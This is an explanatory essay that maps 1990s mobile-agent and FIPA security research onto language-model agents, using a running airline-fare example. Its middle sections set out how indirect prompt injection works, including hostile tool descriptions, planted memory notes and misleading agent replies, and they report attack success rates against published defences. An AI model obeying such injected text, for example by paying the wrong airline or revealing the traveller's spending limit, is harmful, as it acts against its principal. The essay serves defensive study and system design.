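# Security Lessons from Mobile-Agent and FIPA Research for Language-Model Agents

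## Mobile agents, standard agent platforms and language-model agents

A software agent is a program that pursues a goal on behalf of a person or organisation, its principal, without asking for instructions at every step. Computer scientists built such programs long before conversational language models existed, and in the 1990s two strands of that work developed their own security research. One strand dealt with mobile agents, which suspend themselves on one computer, travel over the network with their code and data, and resume on another. The other dealt with agents that may never move but exchange messages in a standard language, on platforms that follow the specifications of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA). Researchers worked out how a visiting program could harm the machine that ran it, how the machine could harm the program, how either could use a false identity,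 and what an attacker could do to messages in transit.

Language-model agents have a different origin. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, and a language-model agent lets such a model choose actions and carry them out through other software. People who build these agents now load instructions and scripts from strangers and hand tasks to machines they do not control. The older findings may therefore help them, though how much depends on how each kind of system works.

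Suppose a traveller asks a buying agent to find a flight from Lisbon to Oslo for no more than €500, and the agent has to collect fares from three airlines, A, B and C. In the 1990s design, the agent travels to each airline's machine in turn, asks for a fare there, and returns with the results. In the present-day design, a language-model agent stays in place and exchanges messages with three agents that the airlines run.

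### Mobile agents

*Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999), a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), simplifies a mobile agent system to two parts, the agent and the agent platform. The platform, or host, is the software and machine that run the agent. The agent consists of code (its instructions) and state (the data it holds at a given moment). It starts from a home platform, normally its most trusted environment. Each move from one platform to another is a hop, and the platforms it visits make up its itinerary.

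The travelling buying agent visits airlines A, B and C, then returns home. Its code requests a fare at each stop and compares it with earlier ones. On departure, its state holds the route, the date and the €500 ceiling. Airline A quotes €420, B quotes €380 and C quotes €400, and the agent adds each quote to its state. In this arrangement, the later airlines can read the earlier quotes, since whoever runs a program can read its code and state.

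Systems differed in how much of the state they moved. A Java applet, a small program that a web browser downloads and runs, travels without any state. At the other extreme, Telescript, a language that the American company General Magic designed for mobile agents, moved a program together with its execution state. Versteeg's *Languages for Mobile Agents* (1997) explains that a Telescript program could execute the statement `go` at any point, even halfway through a procedure. The system carried the program to the destination and restarted it at the line after the `go`, with its local variables and program counter (the record of which instruction comes next) intact. Agent Tcl, from Dartmouth College, did the same with a command named `agent_jump`. Researchers call this strong mobility.

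Aglets, which IBM's research laboratory in Japan built on top of Java, offered weak mobility. An aglet moved with its code and the values stored in its objects, but lost its program counter and its execution stack, which holds local variables and unfinished procedure calls. As a security measure, the Java virtual machine, which executes Java programs, does not let a program refer directly to its own stack, so Aglets could not save the stack for transfer. The programmer had to write a routine that copied everything worth keeping into the aglet's objects just before departure. Versteeg considered this a source of error that Telescript programmers did not have to worry about.

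In the fare errand, a Telescript agent can loop over the three airlines with a `go` inside the loop, and it continues the loop each time it lands. An aglet runs an arrival routine at every stop, and that routine has to check the aglet's saved data to find which airlines are done and which comes next.

Lange's *Mobile Objects and Mobile Agents* gave seven reasons to send out a program instead of having the traveller's computer query each airline over the network. Lange had a stake in the answer, having helped create Aglets before moving to General Magic. An agent that runs on the same machine as a database avoids a long exchange of messages over the network. An agent next to a factory robot can react without waiting for a distant controller. A traveller with an expensive or fragile connection can dispatch an agent, disconnect, and collect it later. Agents can also bring a new communication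 protocol to a machine that lacks it, spread themselves over a network as conditions change, run on different kinds of hardware, and leave a machine that is about to shut down.

In Versteeg's example, an investor wants to know when a share price passes a threshold. A mobile agent sits at the stock exchange's server for days or weeks, watches the sales, and returns when the price passes the threshold, which uses two network transfers. Streaming every sale to the investor's computer would take thousands. But Versteeg also conceded that mobile agents could do nothing that ordinary remote requests could not, though they made it easier to build new functions on top of a server's basic services. Lower network use and convenience were not enough to bring the technology into wide commercial use.

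### FIPA platforms

FIPA focused on how agents communicate. Its aim was interoperability, so that agents written by different firms could find and talk to each other, however each worked internally. It began in 1996 as a non-profit body registered in Geneva, issued its first set of specifications in 1997, and by January 2000 had 56 member companies and universities in 17 countries.

The experimental Agent Management Specification (FIPA, 2000) requires every platform to have exactly one Agent Management System (AMS), which acts as the managing authority. The AMS registers agents, keeps a directory of their identifiers (the "white pages"), oversees migration if the platform supports mobile agents, and can tell an agent to quit and enforce the order. The platform must also have at least one Directory Facilitator (DF), the "yellow pages" where agents advertise services and search for those of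 others, and a message transport service, called the Agent Communication Channel in much of the literature, which carries messages between platforms.

An agent's identifier contains a name that can never change, typically the agent's own name joined by an @ sign to the address of the platform that created it. It can also list addresses where other agents can reach it, and these may change.

If the buying agent runs on a FIPA platform and needs a fare from airline A, it first queries its own Directory Facilitator (DF) for agents that sell flights. DFs can register with one another, so if the local one has no answer, the search may spread to others until it finds airline A's sales agent. The DF does not check that the agent's entry is accurate, and the sales agent can still refuse the business. If the identifier in the entry lacks a usable address, it can name an Agent Management System (AMS)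 that may have one. The buying agent sends that AMS a search request and gets back either a description containing the address or a failure message.

The buying agent then writes its message in FIPA's agent communication language, ACL. *Towards improved trust and security in FIPA agent platforms*, by Poslad and Calisti, describes the format. The message begins with a performative, a word for the message's purpose, in this case `request`. Parameters for the sender, receiver, content and ontology follow in any order. The ontology is the shared vocabulary needed to interpret the content. An envelope around the message carries the destination and a return address, and FIPA calls the message and envelope together a letter. The buying agent passes the letter to the communication channel, which forwards it to airline A's platform for delivery to the sales agent.

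The sales agent reads the performative first and acts according to its published meaning. If it accepts, it answers `agree` and then sends `inform` with the fare as the content. It can also answer `refuse`, and every compliant agent must be able to send `not-understood`. The buying agent relies on the channel to deliver the messages intact and in order. FIPA published a separate security specification in 1998 but later declared it obsolete.

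### Language-model agents

A language model on its own only returns text. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) described how the model suggests steps, the user carries them out one by one, and the model infers what is happening because it cannot see it. An agent addresses this by connecting the model to tools, which are functions that the surrounding program can run, such as a web search, a file reader or a payment form.

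The program gives the model a context containing the developer's instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and everything that has happened so far. The model either answers or calls a tool, giving its name and arguments. The program runs the tool, appends the result to the context and calls the model again, until the model answers without calling another tool. The model receives all of this as one run of text, so an airline's reply sits in the same context as the traveller's instructions, with no marker as precise as a performative to indicate how the model should treat it.

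The model retains nothing between calls, so an agent that has to remember a frequent-flyer number next month needs memory, which consists of notes that the program stores in files or a database and later copies back into the context. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that the agent loads when a task requires it. Skills usually come from someone other than the user. On 24 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that outside services could publish skills alongside their tools. Diario TI's *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias*, a Spanish-language report on the announcement, observed that this gives each service provider influence over how Claude uses its service, and that Anthropic had not explained how the instructions are reviewed.

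Two protocols handle most of the connections relevant here. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) links an application that contains a model to tools and data. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) describes a design in which a developer exposes data or functions through an MCP server, and an AI application connects to that server as a client. For example, an airline could offer a fare-search tool through an MCP server, and a traveller's agent would call it with a route and a date.

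The current version of MCP is named for its release date, 2026-07-28. Its main change, according to the announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), is a stateless core. Earlier versions opened a session with a handshake, after which client and server shared a history. Now each request carries its own protocol version, client identity and list of client capabilities, and any copy of the server can answer it. A server that needs continuity, such as one handling a half-finished booking, issues a reference that appears in the model's context, and the model passes it back as an argument in the next call. State that the connection used to hold therefore now passes through text the model reads and writes. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) announced a move to two releases a year, and the Model Context Protocol roadmap gives 30 March 2027 as the target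 for the next one.

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol links agents to other agents. Google launched it in April 2025 and then donated it to the Linux Foundation. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it, which other agents read to delegate tasks to it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), the first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026 and added signed Agent Cards. The foundation was still describing that version when it took over the project in August. In an example the foundation published, a planning agent delegates a route to a vendor's agent it has never interacted with, and the protocol does not describe which tools the vendor's agent then calls inside its own process.

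In the present-day version of the fare errand, the buying agent reads three Agent Cards, sends three requests over A2A, and receives three replies into its context. It compares the fares of €420, €380 and €400 and pays airline B through a payment tool over MCP. This is close to commercial practice. Google Cloud and PayPal are extending A2A so that shopping and merchant agents can discuss products, prices and orders, with a further protocol to authorise the payment.

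### Who can attack whom

Jansen and Karygiannis sorted the threats to mobile agents by attacker and target. NIST withdrew their guide in August 2018, noting that the environment had become significantly more complex, but the scheme has held up better because it refers only to an agent, a platform and everything outside them. The right-hand column below applies each category to the travelling buying agent.

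| Attacker and target | Attacks | In the fare errand |
|---|---|---|
| Agent against platform | Masquerade, denial of service, unauthorised access | A stranger's agent arrives under the buying agent's name to see fares meant for the traveller |
| Agent against agent | Masquerade, denial of service, repudiation, unauthorised access | Another visitor on airline A's machine poses as the sales agent and asks for card details |
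| Platform against agent | Masquerade, denial of service, eavesdropping, alteration | Airline C's machine changes B's quote from €380 to €480, so that its own €400 looks cheapest |
| Outsiders against the platform | Masquerade, unauthorised access, denial of service, copy and replay | Someone records a purchase order in transit and sends it again, and the traveller pays for two seats |

Masquerade, which means claiming another party's identity, appears in every row, but the damage varies. A masquerading agent can hurt other agents only through the messages it sends and what they do in response, while a masquerading platform receives the visiting agent's code and data. A hostile agent can deny service by consuming a platform's processing time or flooding another agent with messages. A hostile platform can delay a visiting agent's order, refuse to run the agent, or terminate it without notice.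 Repudiation means later denying that a transaction took place. No platform can stop an agent from doing this, though good records make the denial harder to sustain.

An agent platform can eavesdrop on more than communications, because it can watch every instruction the agent executes. Jansen and Karygiannis pointed out that a platform can learn something even from encrypted traffic. If it sees an agent contact a travel agency, it can infer that the agent's owner will soon be away from home and pass that information to a suitcase manufacturer or to burglars.

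The fourth category is broader than its label suggests. It includes attacks between agents on different platforms, attacks between platforms, and conventional break-ins through the operating system, since all of these arrive over the network from outside.

The difficulty also grows with the number of platforms an agent visits. Jansen and Karygiannis distinguished the single-hop problem, in which an agent goes from home to one other platform, from the multi-hop problem, in which it visits several. If the buying agent comes home from C with a false figure for B, either B or C could be responsible, and an alteration that nobody notices at once may be impossible to trace after further stops. Versteeg, drawing on work by Karjoth, Lange and Oshima, reported in 1997 that researchers had found ways to protect hosts from agents and agents from one another, but not agents from their hosts.

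### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Most of the defences rely on three pieces of cryptography. One is the hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing the data almost certainly changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same fingerprint.

To create a digital signature for a document or program, the signer computes its hash and transforms the hash with a private key, which stays secret. Anyone can have the matching public key and use it to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this data.

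A certificate is a signed statement by an authority that a public key belongs to a particular person or organisation. The system of authorities that issue and revoke certificates is called public key infrastructure.

A valid signature on a program shows who signed it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the program is safe. Jansen and Karygiannis worried about this with Authenticode, Microsoft's scheme for signing downloadable code, because many users had come to treat a signature as a reason to trust the software.

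Mobile agent systems commonly used the principal's signature to show whose authority an agent travelled under. They also assumed that the home platform was honest and free of exploitable flaws, and that a public key infrastructure was in place. Even then, protection weakened with each hop. When the buying agent moves from airline A to airline B, the traveller's signature still covers the code and the €500 ceiling, but not the €420 quote the agent collected at A.

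## What counts as code, state and host in a language-model agent

When someone runs a program on an ordinary computer, the operating system treats the program's actions as that person's own. If the person may delete a file, the program may too. David Chess of IBM argued in *Security Issues in Mobile Code Systems* (1998) that programs that travel between computers break this arrangement and several others that conventional security relied on.

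Until then, the usual advice was to stop programs from running on arrival and to make it hard for users to run programs that came over a network. Two early attacks showed why: CHRISTMA EXEC, a Christmas greeting that mailed itself onward from the accounts of people who ran it, and the Internet worm of 1988. Chess thought security specialists could no longer simply say "do not allow", because mobile code systems exist to run programs from elsewhere. Builders of language-model agents are in a similar position, since a buying agent has to read text from strangers to look up a fare.

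Ruobing Pan's lecture slides on the paper list twelve of Chess's assumptions beside their negations. The first is that each action belongs to an identifiable person who intends it. The second is that a system can decide whether to permit an action by looking at the action and at the rights of the user running the program. Suppose airline C's agent replies with its €400 fare and a sentence telling the buying agent to book it at once, and the buying agent does so. The first assumption is false here, because the payment record names the traveller, who wanted airline B's €380 seat. The unwanted payment still passes the check in the second assumption, because the traveller may spend up to €500.

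The table applies the other ten to language-model agents.

| Assumption | With a language-model agent |
|---|---|
| Only people known to the system can execute programs on it | A stranger whose web page the agent reads can influence which programs it runs |
| Each user forms one security domain, and everything in it deserves the same treatment | The traveller's request and an airline's reply sit in one context and deserve different treatment |
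| A single-user computer needs no security | A laptop with one owner still runs an agent on strangers' text |
| Programs come from identifiable and generally trusted sources | Often true of the model, less often of skills |
| Law and custom restrain a program's users from acting against its maker | A model provider usually has a contract with its customers, while the publisher of a free skill may not know who loads it |
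| Serious threats come from attackers who run programs | The traveller runs the agent, and the attacker only has to supply text |
| Programs rarely cross between organisations, and only when people send them | Agents fetch skills, tool descriptions and messages by themselves |
| A running program stays on one machine | Still true of many agents, until a user moves a session elsewhere |
| A program runs on one operating system | Instructions in plain language work on any of them, though scripts may not |
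| The operating system provides the security | To the operating system, a tool call that an attacker's text prompted looks like any other |

Most of these assumptions fail for language-model agents roughly as they failed for mobile code. But in Chess's systems the suspect program came from outside, and a platform could at least recognise that. With a language-model agent, the program that misbehaves is the traveller's own agent, and only the text that triggered the misbehaviour came from outside.

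### Finding the parts

Dividing a mobile agent into code and state was useful because a signature protects only what should stay the same as the agent moves between hosts. Jansen and Karygiannis knew of no general way to detect malicious changes to state, which is supposed to change as the agent works. Reusing the old defences for a language-model agent therefore requires knowing which parts its author fixes in advance (code), which parts accumulate as it runs (state), and which software runs it (host).

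The model's weights, the numbers set in training, belong mainly with the host. Chess held that language interpreters, the programs that read and carry out instructions, had to share the work of security with the operating system. The model is the nearest thing to an interpreter in a language-model agent, since it reads text and picks the next action. Its weights don't change during a task. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, point out that telling a model who runs a company affects only the current session, and that changing the weights takes further training.

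The comparison with an interpreter is imperfect, because training also puts behaviour into the weights, which makes them partly code. Bădică and colleagues describe the knowledge in the weights as a black box. The Java virtual machine has a published specification of what each instruction does, but no such document exists for how a model responds to a sentence.

The rest of the host is the surrounding program and the machine it runs on, including the user's files and passwords. If a company offers the model over the network, that company's servers are also part of the host, because they receive the context every time the program calls the model. One agent can therefore have two hosts with different owners.

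The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the agent. It acts as code because the developer sets it before the agent starts a task and could sign it. But training only makes the model likely to follow it.

The context begins with this code and then fills with state. A Telescript agent would have stored airline B's €380 fare in a variable and compared it with other numbers. A language-model agent receives the fare in a passage of text, and its next action depends on the whole passage. According to *Security for Mobile Agents*, a paper on security requirements, the main complication that mobile agents add is that their state can change in ways that impair how they work, while they run on machines that deserve different degrees of trust. A language-model agent can have this problem while staying on one machine.

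Memory is state that outlasts the session. Bădică and colleagues treat the context as an agent's short-term memory and list libraries of skills under long-term memory, alongside records of past experience. In long-term memory, a fact and a procedure can look much the same. An agent may have one saved note that the traveller likes aisle seats and another to always book with airline C. It retrieves both as text, but the second could change a purchase months after someone planted it.

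Developers intend skills as code, tool descriptions as documentation and messages from other agents as data. The model reads all three in its context, so any of them may direct what it does.

### How outside text comes to act as code

The argument that received text can work like a visiting program has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A language-model agent chooses its actions on the basis of its whole context.
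2. People other than its principal write part of that context.
3. No known method makes a model reliably separate instructions that it should follow from data that it should only use.
4. Outside text can therefore cause actions, and the agent carries them out with its own privileges.

Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. The OpenAI report *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a direct form, in which a user tries to override the developer, from an indirect form, in which the hostile text is in a web page, document or tool output. The indirect form resembles visiting code because neither the user nor the developer wrote the text.

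The first two premises describe how these agents work, and a developer cannot remove the properties they describe without losing most of the benefit. For example, Airline B's price of €380 must be able to change what the buying agent does next.

People disagree about the third premise. For decades, programs have been able to send a database the command and the customer's input separately, so that the database never executes the input. The nearest equivalent for language models is the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues describe as a ranking of system, developer, user and tool text. In their description, every input carries a label, and training teaches the model to respect the ranking when instructions conflict. Under this scheme, the model should follow the traveller's request over an order in an airline's reply. Whether it does depends on its judgement each time, so the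 premise needs to be tested with measurements.

### How well defences hold

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test scenarios in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Older tests used a fixed list of injected texts. In an adaptive test, the attacker revises the text after seeing how the defence responds.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences, choosing for each an adaptive attack that seemed likely to work. They used automated search, reinforcement learning (training by reward), optimisation based on the model's internal calculations, and a contest with over 500 people. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the twelve.

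Two of the defenses changed the prompt, either by marking trusted text or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Both let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tool-using tasks, but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. A model trained by its developers to resist injections let through 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. Among separate filters that classify text as safe or unsafe, the most effective, PIGuard, still let through 71% of the adaptive attacks.

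The figures can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested each one on its original benchmark. Some of the twelve were also designed to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The attackers had ample computing power, since the aim was to learn whether a defence could fail rather than how much effort that took.

Models have improved since. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final answer. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could read the conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian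 and colleagues regard the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

Companies now automate the attacker as well. At OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues trained one model to write injections while training a varied set of other models to resist them. The attacking model could alter one tool response or a few unprivileged files. It found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series and did better than the human contestants on the competition's scenarios. OpenAI used it to harden GPT-5.6, which Wallace and colleagues call the company's most robust model so far, though they add that robustness "remains far from solved".

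The newest figures come from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026). It reports that fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025, and that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the competition work on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin and colleagues therefore built a harder test of 100 scenarios. In each one, the agent works on a user's task, and the attacker controls text in the last tool result and has to make the agent call one specific, unrelated tool with the right arguments. The attacker was a group of sixteen agents that shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts per scenario.

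Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant of the seven models, held out in 87 scenarios through the first 150 attempts and in 66 through all 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash held out in 34 scenarios through the first 150 attempts and in 10 through all 320. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each held out in only one scenario through all 320.

Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless target actions so that a model could not pass merely by recognising something dangerous. This choice suits the third premise, which concerns whether text can steer the model at all, but it may overstate how easily the same text would cause a theft. They argue that harmless steps can add up to harm. For example, listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they amount to ransomware.

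The tests also ran with Google's defences outside the Gemini models switched off, and included no models from OpenAI or Anthropic. In a smaller trial with those defences on, a weaker version of the attacker broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts.

Defences that do not depend on the model's judgement have done better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks against nine configurations for keeping a model from revealing secrets. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary application code, which inspected each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. However, checking answers for a known secret is a much narrower job than deciding whether a payment is legitimate.

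*AutoDojo* (2026) tests ten defences on agents. With GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. Five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero, but only Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against a policy outside the model, did the same against adaptive attacks. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), adaptive attacks on agents protected by Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, and non-adaptive attacks 4.2%. The paper tests only one hand-written adaptive attack and calls the result suggestive.

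The third premise therefore holds if it refers to the model's own ability to tell instructions from data. It does not rule out designs that prevent untrusted text from controlling the agent, and these designs belong with the other ways of protecting a platform.

### Where text and code differ

A visiting program does the same thing every time it runs in the same conditions, whereas injected text only sometimes works. That difference may be decisive for an attacker with one chance against one careful agent, but attackers often have more chances. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5% success rate would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues found that the share of successful attempts stayed roughly constant throughout their competition. A page that thousands of agents read also gives its writer thousands of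 attempts without any feedback. The uncertainty also makes defence harder, because reviewers can't work out what a paragraph will do by analysing it, as they sometimes can with a short program.

Training greatly lowers the probability. Against the strongest attacker, Gemini 3.6 Flash held out through 150 attempts in 3 scenarios, and Gemini 4 Argon did so in 87. If this continued, the third premise could eventually fail, but attackers improve along with the models they use. When Kurakin and colleagues used any of three older Gemini models as the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack in the first 150 attempts. It lost 13 scenarios only when the attacker was another copy of Gemini 4 Argon. A resistance rate therefore depends partly on the attackers available at the time. Wallace and colleagues hope to help defenders benefit from this by using each stronger model to train a stronger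 attacker, then training the next model against it.

The remaining difference makes text harder to confine than code. A mobile-agent platform could run each visiting program in an isolated area with limited permissions, and could stop or remove that program separately. An airline's reply has no isolated area of its own. If the model obeys the reply, the traveller's agent carries out the resulting action, so the platform has to confine the whole agent rather than the reply alone.

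*NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026), a submission by the Future of Life Institute to the US standards agency, concludes that indirect prompt injection "has no analog in conventional security". That seems right about the mechanism, but the result does seem to have an analog, since Chess had already described programs that use an authorised user's own rights for undesirable ends. Mallah himself recommends some long-standing remedies, such as granting the fewest permissions a task needs and prioritising fixed controls outside the model.

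### Four cases

A skill with scripts fits the old terms best. Suppose the traveller installs a fare-comparison skill with a page of instructions and a script that converts currencies. The script is visiting code in the 1990s sense, since a stranger wrote it and it runs on the traveller's machine. The instructions are also visiting code, but the model interprets them. The publisher fixes both in advance, so one signature can cover the package. A platform can contain the script by running it in a sandbox, cut off from the traveller's files, but the instructions still reach the model, which can act on them with the payment tool.

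A tool description can also act as code, though it looks less like it. Airline A's MCP server describes its fare-search tool in a few sentences, which go into the buying agent's context. The tool itself runs on the airline's server, not on the traveller's computer. If the description requires every search to include the customer's maximum price, the model may well comply and reveal the €500 ceiling to the airline. The description has then added a step to what the agent does. On a FIPA platform, a false entry in the Directory Facilitator could send an agent to the wrong seller, but it could not add a step to the agent's program. The airline can also reword the description after the traveller has approved the tool, in which case the approval covers text that is no longer in use.

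Moving a session from a laptop to the cloud is the closest equivalent to a mobile agent's move between hosts. Suppose the traveller starts the errand on a laptop and a cloud service continues it. The transcript, stored notes and any working files move to another machine, where a new copy of the surrounding program resumes the work. As with an aglet, the program counter does not have to move, because the model can tell from the transcript which airlines have answered. The weights do not have to move either if both machines call the same provider.

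The agent has still changed hosts. The cloud operator can now read the fares and the spending limit, and could alter them before the session returns to the laptop. Under the current version of MCP, the transcript may also contain the reference to a half-finished booking. Anyone who obtains the transcript could use that reference unless the airline's server ties it to a particular login.

A reply from another company's agent is the hardest to classify. Its sender presents it as data, and in FIPA's language it would be an `inform` message. Suppose airline C's agent replies that its fare is €400 and adds that airline B charges extra for cabin bags. A conventional program would take the fare and ignore the rest. A language-model buying agent ought to consider the claim about bags if it is true, so filtering out everything except the price would make it worse at its job. But a false claim could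 steer the purchase without containing any instruction. Jansen and Karygiannis considered it especially insidious for one agent to modify another's code, since this could turn a trusted agent into a malicious one. They expected this on platforms with weak controls, where one agent could reach another's code directly. A persuasive or hostile reply can have a comparable effect through the ordinary message channel, even if the platform's access controls work as intended.

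The other company's agent can also take on part of the host's role. It receives a single question if the traveller's agent asks only for a fare, but if it is asked to make the whole booking, it receives the passenger's name, the dates and perhaps the card details, and does the work on a machine that the traveller cannot inspect. Mallah reports that reliable authentication between agents is almost entirely absent, so the traveller's agent may not know whose machine that is.

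## Protecting a platform from the agents it runs

A malicious agent can attack the platform that runs it or other agents there. Airline A takes this risk whenever it lets a stranger's buying agent run on its machine. The agent could read other customers' bookings, lower the fare in the database before buying, or use so much processing time that nobody else can book. Jansen and Karygiannis observed that many security policies require services to shut down once the audit log is full, so an agent can stop those services by filling the log with failed login attempts.

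Software firms usually reduce such risks by reviewing and testing code before they run it. A mobile-agent platform receives code without this review, so it has to limit what the code can do. The usual design gives each agent a separate area and puts a reference monitor between the areas. Jansen and Karygiannis required that every access pass through the monitor, that no agent be able to alter it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test.

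### Confining a program's memory

Software fault isolation began as protection against mistakes. *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) addressed programs that load add-ons from other companies, such as the desktop publishing program Quark XPress. A bug in an add-on could corrupt Quark's own data, and customers could not tell whose fault it was.

Hardware can separate a program from an add-on by giving each its own address space, the range of memory locations it can refer to. Every call between the two then has to go through the operating system. On one of the workstations Wahbe and colleagues used, a round trip between address spaces took about 205 microseconds, compared with 0.1 microseconds for an ordinary procedure call. They instead kept both in one address space and changed the add-on's code.

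The platform reserves one block of memory for the add-on's code and another for its data, so that all addresses in a block begin with the same digits. For example, addresses in the data block might begin with 27. Before each instruction that writes to an address that can't be checked in advance, a modified compiler inserts two instructions. The first erases the leading digits of the target address, and the second replaces them with 27. An attempt to write to 314056 then writes to 274056, inside the add-on's own block. (The real scheme uses binary digits.) The add-on can still corrupt its own data, but not data outside its block. The compiler handles jumps to other parts of the program the same way, using the leading digits of the code block.

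A hostile add-on might try to jump past the inserted instructions to the write. The inserted code therefore keeps the corrected address in a register, a storage slot in the processor, that the add-on's own code never uses. The register holds an address that begins with 27 whichever route the add-on takes. A verifier checks the finished code when the platform loads it, so the platform doesn't have to trust whoever compiled it.

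The isolated programs ran about 4% slower on average, and a call between add-on and main program took 1.1 microseconds. In a test with the Postgres database, isolating add-on code this way slowed four queries by 1.7% to 5.7%. Wahbe and colleagues estimated that separate address spaces would have slowed them by 19% to 39%.

The 4% overhead covered checks on writes and jumps only. A visiting agent confined this way on airline A's machine could read another customer's booking but not change it. Checking reads as well raised the average overhead to about 22% on one type of machine and 18% on the other. Memory limits also don't control requests to the operating system, such as deleting a file, so Wahbe and colleagues routed those through trusted code that decided which ones were safe. Lucco and Wahbe later used fault isolation in a system for mobile code, which they and Sharp presented in *Omniware*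 as a way to run the same compiled program safely on different kinds of machine.

### Interpreters that withhold commands

Most mobile agents were written in interpreted languages, so they ran through an interpreter instead of directly on the processor, and the interpreter could refuse some of their instructions. Jansen and Karygiannis named an obvious one to refuse, the command that executes an arbitrary string of data as a program.

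Safe Tcl, a restricted form of the scripting language Tcl, uses two interpreters. Agent Tcl, as Versteeg described it, applied this design by running each visiting agent in a "safe" interpreter that hides every command reaching outside it. If the agent invokes a hidden command, a master interpreter checks the policy that the server's administrator has written for that agent and, if the policy permits, runs the command on the agent's behalf. Airline A's administrator could use such a policy to let a buying agent open the fare list but not the passenger list.

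Before a downloaded program starts, the Java virtual machine inspects its compiled code. While the program runs, the virtual machine checks that it stays within the bounds of its arrays and uses each object according to its type. The program therefore cannot make up a memory address and read what is there. To reach a file or a network connection, it has to call Java's standard libraries, where a component named the security manager grants or denies access. By default, an applet could open connections only to the computer it came from.

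Obliq, an experimental language from Digital Equipment Corporation, limited an agent to what its sender passed to it or what it already had a name for, rather than listing forbidden commands. Each name still referred to the same thing as on the sender's machine, so to use a database on an airline's machine, the agent needed a reference that the airline had chosen to export. Telescript also let a program restrict a reference before handing it over. In an example from White's *Mobile Agent White Paper* (1996), a warehouse gives visiting shopper agents a protected reference to its catalogue. They can read the prices, but the interpreter raises an error if they try to change one.

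An administrator also needs a way to write the policy. *A Security Model for Aglets* (Karjoth, Lange and Oshima, 1997) proposed rules that link a description of an agent to a set of privileges. The description could name who wrote the agent, who launched it or which platform it came from. The privileges could be as narrow as access to one directory, one pop-up window, 12 megabytes of memory or 200 kilobytes of disk. If several rules applied to one agent, a rule that denied a privilege overrode any that granted it.

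Karjoth and colleagues acknowledged that enforcing the limits on resource use might require changes to the Java virtual machine, which could not monitor how much each agent consumed. They also planned rules based on an agent's past actions. For example, a platform might allow network access only to agents that had not yet read any files, which would prevent an agent from reading a file and then sending its contents elsewhere.

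### Permits that run out

Telescript built consumption limits into the language. A permit sets what an agent may do and how much of the platform's resources it may use. The agent can read its permit but not extend it. A lecture slide, *Telescript agents*, lists some of the permit's entries: the agent's age, extent and priority, and whether it may travel, create other agents, or grant and deny rights.

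White distinguished two kinds of limit. The interpreter blocks any instruction that an agent's permit does not cover, and it destroys an agent that exceeds a limit on, for example, its lifetime in seconds, its size in bytes or its amount of computation. An agent that creates others must share its own allowance with them, so it cannot increase the total by creating more agents.

Three parties can set a permit: the agent's principal, the operator of the place it visits, and the operator of the surrounding region, a group of places under one authority. The agent may do only what all three allow. If the traveller grants the buying agent 60 seconds of computing, airline A grants 20 and the region's operator grants 30, the agent has 20 seconds at airline A. When it leaves, the airline's limit ends and the next platform's takes effect.

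An agent destroyed during its trip returns no results, so White's sample shopping agent puts itself under a stricter permit while it shops, one that allows it 90% of its available time and computation. If the agent exceeds this self-imposed limit, the interpreter notifies it instead of destroying it, and it uses the remaining 10% to return.

### Code that arrives with a proof

Fault isolation and interpreters check a program as it runs. Proof-carrying code instead requires the program's producer to prove beforehand that the program obeys the platform's safety rules.

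1. The platform publishes its rules, for example that a visiting program may write only to memory cells 1000 to 1099.
2. The producer writes the program and a formal proof that it follows them.
3. The platform works out from the program itself what the proof has to establish. If a loop writes to cell 1000 + *i* for each *i* from 0 to 99, the statement is that 0 ≤ *i* ≤ 99 implies 1000 ≤ 1000 + *i* ≤ 1099.
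4. The platform checks that the proof establishes this statement, then runs the program without further checks.

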